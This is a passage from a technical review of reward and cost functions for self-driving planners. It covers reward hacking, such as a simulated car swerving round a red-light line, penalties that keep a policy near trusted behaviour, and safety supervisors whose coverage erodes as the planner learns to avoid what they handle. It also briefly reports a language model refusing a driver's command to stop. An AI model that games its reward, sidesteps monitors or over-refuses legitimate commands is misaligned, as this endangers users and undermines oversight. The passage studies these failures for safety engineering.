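An attempt to reproduce the method shows how the reward can still go wrong. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained much smaller networks on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their better-studied model scored 29 on CARLA's test routes, against GIGAFLOW's 93. Their simulator represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and penalises the car for crossing it. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed, the car had swung into the oncoming lane and driven round the end of the line.

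This is reward hacking, as in the boat race. The researchers propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction on red. They don't know why GIGAFLOW had so few violations, since as far as they can tell it used a very similar penalty.

Randomising the weights also doesn't settle which final weights to use. In the Tartu version, reaching a waypoint earns 0.25 and a collision at 10 metres per second loses at most 2, even at the safest weights, so reaching eight waypoints offsets a crash. At that speed, with waypoints the usual five seconds apart, this takes about 400 metres of driving, a lower standard than in the crowd task in the Knox review.

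### Learning the reward from human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) object that GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned reward terms. They use a simpler reward, which is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. A car trained on this reward alone may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, so they first train a small network to imitate human drivers, then penalise the self-play policy for choosing actions to which that network assigns low probability.

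With thirty minutes of human driving data, the car's at-fault collisions among replayed human traffic fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per cent of scenarios. The figure was 1.6 per cent for an imitation planner trained on the full Waymo dataset, about 52 days of driving. But the car trained with thirty minutes of data left the road in 1.4 per cent of scenarios, up from 0.6, which offset part of the gain. *SPACeR* (2025) applies a similar idea on a larger scale, using a big model trained on human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play.

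Human data can also supply the reward itself. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the recorded drivers would be doing nearly the best they could. Many functions fit equally well, including one that gives 0 for everything. Traditionally, the method learns only the weights, so the designer still has to choose the attributes. A neural network can learn a reward without chosen attributes, but Knox and colleagues point out that nobody can then check the result against a known true reward, which is hard to accept in a safety-critical system.

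### Learning from comparisons between drives

Designers can also learn a driving reward from people's choices between pairs of clips, as developers do with pairs of answers for language models. The standard method assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{G(A)}}{e^{G(A)} + e^{G(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}$$

G is the sum of the learned rewards in a clip. If clip A's sum is 2 higher than the other clip's, the model predicts that 88 per cent of people will choose A. Training adjusts the reward function to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

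Researchers disagree about whether people judge clips by summed reward. Suppose the true reward is −1 per second, and both clips last ten seconds. In one, the car waits for a pedestrian to cross. In the other, it sails past its exit and adds 40 seconds to the trip. Both sums are −10, so the formula predicts an even split, but almost anyone would prefer the first. The alternative is to assume that people judge by regret, meaning how much worse the clip leaves the car than the best possible driving would have:

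$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(G + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

V* is the highest return available from a situation. This version assumes that the outcome of each action is certain. The waiting car has a regret of 0 and the other has 40. Replacing G in the preference formula with minus the regret gives the right prediction.

The choice affects the learned reward. A learner that assumes summed reward might account for people's preference for one clip by giving points for taking exits. A car trained on that reward could then take exits it doesn't need. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022), which shares some authors with the Knox review, tested both models in a simple grid world and found that regret predicted people's choices better and led to better policies. Regret is harder to use, because the learner must work out the best possible driving under every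 reward function it considers, and people watching a clip may not know what the best driving was.

Driving research has so far used human judgement more often in other forms, such as the rater marks that Lu and colleagues turned into a reward. Chang and colleagues used preferences between trajectories to check their ranked rules rather than for training, and report that the two agree well. The distinction matters because a planner that optimises a learned reward will exploit the reward's errors, as the over-optimisation curves for language models showed.

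### Rewards from language models

A language model can write the reward function as code. This saves labour, but Abouelazm and colleagues note that the result is still a sum of several terms, so the problem of weighting them remains. The code also needs the same checks as code written by a person, because such rewards often led to specification gaming with simulated robot hands.

Alternatively, a model that can interpret images can judge the drives, and its judgments become the proxy. If the images come from the front camera, they won't show the pedestrian whom the car has just splashed. A planner trained on these judgments may learn to drive in a way that looks careful on that camera, much as the robot hand learned to look as if it had grasped the object.

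Explicit rules are easier to inspect. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) trains a driving model with a reward that averages its compliance over the traffic rules that apply in a scene, and penalises it for departing from an expert's actions. Averaging allows trade-offs between rules that a ranking avoids. If ten rules apply and each scores 0 or 1, a car that runs a red light and obeys the other nine still averages 0.9. The reward has no term for completing the trip and relies on the expert's example for that.

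### Searching for bad rankings before training

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found no automatic way to validate reward functions and suggested tools that generate dangerous scenarios as a starting point. Those tools normally test a trained car, but a reward function can be tested without one. The search needs only two drives in the same scene, a trusted judgement of which is better, and the reward function's score for each. It looks for scenes in which the worse drive gets the higher score.

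*ScenicRules* provides many of the tools for writing a better cost function. Its scenarios are short programs that give ranges instead of fixed values for things like the other car's speed or the braking force, so one program can produce many different scenes. It also turns a rulebook into a number by giving each violated rule a weight of 2^m, where m is the number of lower-priority rules. With four fully ranked rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule is worse than breaking the other three together (8 against 7).

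Such a search should find a flaw in CaRL's reward almost at once. If collisions are ranked first and progress last, a car that crashes halfway has an error of at least 8 and a parked car has an error of 1, but the reward gives the crash 49 and the parked car 0. The designer could fix this before a week of training.

Chang and colleagues built their benchmark to find failures in driving systems, so using it to find failures in reward functions would take some extra work. The trajectory alignment coefficient also helps check a reward by comparing its rankings with a person's, but somebody has to supply informative pairs of drives. The 2021 work on assisted reward design came closest to a full search, by looking for scenes in which a proposed reward might fail and letting the designer revise it.

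This kind of search can find only disagreements between the reward and the reference. If neither the rulebook nor the reward covers splashing pedestrians, both will rank the two-second saving first, and the search will report no problem.

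## How can a system be kept safe when its cost function is known to be imperfect?

Checking a cost function's rankings against a reference reveals only the errors that the reference covers, so any cost function for driving will still have some. Engineers can limit the damage by designing the planner to treat the cost function as evidence of what its designer wanted, keeping the policy close to behaviour that people already trust during training, and using a separate supervisor to block dangerous actions on the road.

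### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. They check that it leads to good behaviour in those situations, but the values it assigns elsewhere may be arbitrary. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written function as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that the better the behaviour a function produces in the training environment, judged by the intended reward, the more likely a designer is to write it.

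"Inverse Reward Design" describes a robot that has to reach a target quickly and should prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the training maps contain none. On a map with lava, a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive straight through it.

Let the reward of a trajectory ξ be a weighted sum w·φ(ξ), where φ counts features, such as the grass squares crossed, and w holds their weights. The designer wrote the weights w̃, and φ̃ is the average feature count of the trajectories that w̃ produces in training. The probability that the true weights are w is then

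$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\; P(w)$$

P(w) is the probability of the weights w before anyone has seen the written reward, and a higher β assumes a more reliable designer. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written. Without Z(w), weights that give all behaviour a high reward would get too high a probability.

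Suppose the designer could have written only two reward functions, one that leads the robot across five dirt squares and one that leads it across three grass squares, and wrote the first. Let β be 1 and the true weight of dirt be −1. If the true weight of grass is −3, the dirt route has a true reward of −5 and the grass route −9, so the designer would have chosen the first function with probability e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁹) = 0.98. If the true weight of grass is −1, the rewards are −5 and −3, and the probability is 0.12. If the two possible weights of grass were equally likely beforehand, the designer's choice raises the probability that the true weight is −3 from 50 to 89 per cent.

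Neither route contains lava, so the weight of lava cancels out of the calculation and the probabilities of its possible values do not change. The method can therefore distinguish a low penalty that the designer tested from one the designer never had reason to think about.

This uncertainty helps only if the planner uses it. Suppose that lava's weight could be −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, and that a shortcut crosses three dirt squares and one lava square, while a detour crosses eight dirt squares. The shortcut is worth −3 on average and the detour −8, so a planner that maximises expected reward drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case instead, using a sample of weights drawn from the formula above:

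$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w}\; w\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

The shortcut could be worth as little as −13, so the robot takes the detour.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because rewards are relative. If standing still counts as zero under every set of weights, the robot tends to stay where it is when it meets something unfamiliar, which would be dangerous for a car in a moving lane. In preliminary tests, the researchers got better results when they used the average features of behaviour in training as the reference point.

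The main experiments used small grid maps, with 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass in training and 5 per cent lava in testing. In the simpler tests, the robot could detect lava but had no meaningful weight for it, and inverse reward design made it enter lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. The method also reduced reward hacking in a version where two sensors agreed during training but one later classified lava as the target. Training had given no reason to prefer either sensor, so the robot went to a target that both detected.

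In harder tests, the robot had only 50 numbers describing each square and no lava detector. The method still worked well when the designer's reward was a linear function of those numbers. It did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could label lava as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on linear rewards and has to solve planning problems during inference, which is hard to scale. It also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. For example, a car trained without snow might refuse to drive on any snowy street. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be more useful than always assuming the worst.

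The method also assumes that the designer's cost function produces roughly the right behaviour in training. If a simulated car often crashes in training because its collision penalty is tiny, and the designer keeps that penalty, the crashes will count as evidence that crashing is acceptable.

### Keeping the policy near trusted behaviour

The simulated cars that blocked on-ramps did something that hardly ever happens under the base policy, a model of ordinary human driving. A penalty for entering situations that are rare under the base policy would discourage this. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much the true reward improves:

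$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and each σ is the spread of that reward under the base policy. χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their time. If μ(s, a) is the share of time a policy spends taking action a in situation s, then

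$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_{\pi}(s,a) - \mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

Suppose r is 0.8. If training raises the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations and χ² is 0.25, the true reward must rise by at least (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1 standard deviation and χ² to 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the true reward has improved, although it may have.

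A weak correlation makes the guarantee nearly useless. The proxy gain can never exceed the square root of χ², and with a correlation of r = 0.1, it would have to reach 99.5 per cent of that maximum before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

The bound suggests maximising the proxy return minus a penalty:

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

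Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares only the actions the two policies choose in each situation. Small differences in action can add up. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. The adapted driving planner in *Beyond the Benchmark* had a similar problem, because each of its plans began slightly too fast. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general, so they also penalise differences in the situations the policies reach. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

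They also replace the usual KL divergence with χ², which penalizes visits to rare situations much more heavily. If a situation becomes 1,000 times as common as under the base policy, each visit adds about 7 to the KL penalty and about 1,000 to χ². χ² can't be calculated exactly in a large task, so they estimate it using a second neural network that learns to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

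The table shows the median true reward over five training runs in each of four tasks. Higher is better, and each penalty column gives the best result for that kind of penalty.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations reached | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,290 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
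| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | equivalent | – |

When the penalty applied to the situations reached, it closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only about a fifth in the pandemic task. For the language model, the "true" reward was a larger learned model, which the researchers found could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

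These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalty weight. A developer who has only the proxy could not do that and would not know r either. Also, not every version of the penalty works reliably. One version in the traffic task had a median of −1,340 but a standard deviation of 22,600, the spread one would expect if one of the five runs had hacked the proxy as badly as with no penalty.

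### When the base policy is poor

The theorem guarantees only that the new policy is no worse than the old one, so the guarantee is weak if the base policy is reckless. If the base policy is near-optimal, any policy that satisfies the bound will be near-optimal too.

A poor base policy also weakens the penalty for bad habits. Suppose the human drivers it copies roll through 10 per cent of stop signs. Considering only this choice, a new policy that rolls through 20 per cent has √χ² = 0.33. If the drivers had rolled through only one sign in 10,000, the same increase of ten percentage points would give √χ² = 10, a penalty 30 times as large. A proxy that rewards short trips can easily outweigh the smaller penalty.

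The χ² penalty can also rule out good behaviour, because χ² becomes infinite if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does. The method therefore cannot teach a car an emergency manoeuvre that is missing from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed other cases in which a better policy uses only behaviour found in the base policy, but the bound never rises above zero. In these cases the penalty prevents hacking, but the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

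### A supervisor with the power to brake

Engineers can also restrict what a trained planner may do on the road. Salay and colleagues recommended defining a "safety envelope" of known safe behaviours and letting the learned component choose only among them. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC describe a similar arrangement in their technical report TR 5469, where a conventional program works out an acceptable range of actions and limits the learned controller to it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces that report unchanged.

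A simple distance rule shows how this could work. A car travels at speed v behind another at speed u. If the car ahead brakes at a rate B, and the car behind reacts after ρ seconds and brakes at a lower rate b, the gap must be at least

$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2B}$$

At 25 metres per second for both cars, with ρ = 0.5, b = 6 and B = 8, the minimum gap is about 26 metres. The supervisor brakes whenever the gap is smaller, regardless of the planner's reward function. This would stop the planner from tailgating at equal speed to keep its time to collision infinite.

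The rule is also a specification, and an engineer has to choose its numbers. If worn tyres reduce b to 4, the minimum gap doubles to 52 metres. If the car ahead might hit a wall and stop instantly, even a car with good brakes needs 65 metres. Other drivers would keep moving into a gap that long, and the car would keep dropping back to restore it. The engineer therefore faces the same trade-off between safety and progress as the designer of the cost function, although a few distances and braking rates are easier to inspect than a neural network. A planner rewarded for progress will also tend to drive at the limit the rule allows, so any error in the rule matters.

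TR 5469 warns that overly tight limits can make the learned component behave just like the limiter, which removes the reason for using it. It adds that limiting each action separately is usually not enough for a moving system. A car cannot stop instantly, so the supervisor has to act while the car can still reach a safe state. Control theory has methods for calculating a region that the system cannot leave even under some worst-case commands, but the resulting limits tend to be conservative.

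A supervisor controls only the hazards that somebody has specified, so a distance rule does not slow a car for puddles or stop it for a school bus. A supervisor that uses the same sensors as the planner also has the same blind spots, so it could not detect tailgating where those sensors fail.

### How training can erode a monitor's usefulness

A reliable monitor seems to make testing faster. If the planner creates a dangerous situation every 1,000 kilometres and the monitor prevents 99.9 per cent of the resulting crashes, the car should crash once per million kilometres. Measuring these two figures separately takes much less driving than measuring the crash rate directly. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes this kind of pairing for cars, with a simple, verified monitor checking a learned component that is too complex to verify.

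Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether the shortcut remains valid as the planner improves. They trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions during training. The monitor used a separate laser sensor and triggered emergency braking based on distance and relative speed. The researchers ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then replayed the same drives with it to measure its coverage, the share of crashes it prevented.

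The table compares the second version with the fifth, which was the safest on its own.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 to 0.29 | 76% to 57% | 0.120 to 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 to 0.32 | 73% to 54% | 0.130 to 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 to 0.51 | 75% to 60% | 0.173 to 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 to 0.55 | 74% to 60% | 0.192 to 0.220 |

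Training made the network safer on its own but made the network and monitor together slightly more dangerous. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining situations were too difficult for the monitor. In default traffic, the monitor's coverage had to stay above 59 per cent for the car to be at least as safe as before, but it fell to 57 per cent. A team that assumed unchanged coverage would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four conditions, whereas the actual average was 0.174.

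The effect may be weaker in a real car. The simulated car was so immature that even its best version crashed about every two to three kilometres, and all five versions came from a single training run. With the monitor, the fifth version was still safer than the first. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does.

The test also favoured the monitor by letting it brake only in the last two seconds before a known crash, so its false alarms had no consequences. It raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 per cent of safe moments, or one every 10 to 25 seconds on average if each of the simulator's ten steps per second counts as a moment. No manufacturer could let a monitor brake that often. Fear of false alarms was also behind Uber's braking delay in Tempe.

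A team should test the planner and monitor together after every update. It may also need to switch the monitor off for part of training. If the monitor prevents every crash in the simulator and its interventions carry no penalty, training does little to teach the planner to avoid the situations that trigger the monitor.

### What the standards ask for

Salay and colleagues found that ISO 26262 can accommodate reward faults, but the standard assumes that engineers fully specify how a component should behave and check each stage of the design against that specification. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data and loss function replaces this specification in machine learning. Changing a weight in the loss therefore changes the specification, and engineers should review it as they would any other specification change.

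ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, so splashing a pedestrian would not count. Many of the milder side effects of a bad cost function are therefore outside the standard's scope.

TR 5469 illustrates reward hacking with a camera system rewarded for detecting people, which follows the people it has found and misses events elsewhere. TR 5469 suggests two remedies. An independent system can check whether the learned component has earned its reward, and learn to counter ways of exploiting the reward. Alternatively, developers can train a separate reward function in advance, based only on the desired outcome.

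The independent check would help with a car that avoids its penalty by driving where its sensors fail, because the reward it reports is false. The hurried policy that collides on one trip in a hundred would pass the check, since it earns its reward as the designer wrote it. Somebody still has to define the desired outcome for the separate reward function, which is the original problem. TR 5469 also warns that metrics leave out information and can hide safety problems, so it recommends using several. As a technical report, it gives guidance rather than requirements.

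ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, because the system's abilities or design are insufficient. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, explains that it requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal and targets for testing whether the system meets it. He expresses the idea as a contract. Whenever the assumptions A about the surroundings hold, the system's output should satisfy the guarantees G. Since nobody can prove this for every input, the system is acceptable if

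$$P(G \text{ holds} \mid A \text{ holds}) \ge AC$$

where AC is the acceptance criterion. This approach judges the resulting behaviour, so it can expose a bad cost function without anyone examining the formula.

Developers can exploit the contract too, by narrowing its assumptions instead of improving the system. Suppose a car fails in 10 of 1,000 encounters, and 8 of the failures happen among the 100 encounters in heavy rain. Its success rate is 99.0 per cent. If the developer adds "no heavy rain" to the assumptions, the same car's rate rises to 99.8 per cent. The added assumption is legitimate only if the car stays off the road in heavy rain. Burton notes that developers need a separate argument that the assumptions hold during operation.

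ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in road vehicles. It comes closest to addressing the choice of objective because it includes "value alignment", meaning that the system should behave in line with human values and intentions. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) report in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* that the document gives value alignment only a few short sections. Its suggestions include adversarial testing, ethical frameworks, written values and reward modelling.

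Feakins and colleagues tried to build a safety argument on this basis for language models that turn a driver's spoken commands into vehicle controls, but concluded that the available solutions were incomplete. When they tested four models on 30 commands, one model refused an instruction to stop. The researchers link this to overrefusal, in which training to avoid harmful requests makes a model reject legitimate ones.

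According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable requirements for the AI component, such as error rates. Engineers can introduce a poor proxy during that translation. For example, a team might turn "do not hit pedestrians" into a detection rate that counts a distant pedestrian and one stepping off the kerb equally.

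Firmer rules may come from TS 22440, a technical specification that ISO and IEC are developing. Its first part will set requirements for functional safety and AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute DIN. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

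### Justifying a cost function in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around one. Burton says it is essential to argue that the safety requirements themselves have no significant gaps, but does not develop that argument. A cost function needs the same kind of justification because it helps determine what the system learns to do.

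The findings on driving rewards and planners suggest what this part of a safety case should contain:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every known harm has a term in the formula, a limit, a supervisor rule or a stated reason for leaving it out | A list of the people affected, reviewed by someone who did not write the formula |
| The formula ranks imperfect drives sensibly | Comparisons such as a crash against a parked car, the implied kilometres per collision, and a search for bad rankings |
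| The system cannot raise its score by misleading its own sensors | Checks of measured values against true positions in simulation and against independent sensors on the road |
| Optimisation improved driving as well as the score | Closed-loop tests against the base policy, with the real vehicle's controller and measures not used in training |
| The supervisor controls the remaining danger | Coverage and false alarms for the current version of the planner |

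Each claim in a safety case should state the assumptions it depends on, so that the team knows when to recheck it. In the simplified version of Waymo's school-bus failure, the car waited only while its estimated probability of being in the bus's way stayed at or below 0.3. A reviewer could have calculated that limit from the two penalties, and the safety case would then have had to state it as an assumption about the prediction software. If a release pushed the estimate above the limit, testing would have shown that the assumption was violated before any car passed a bus.
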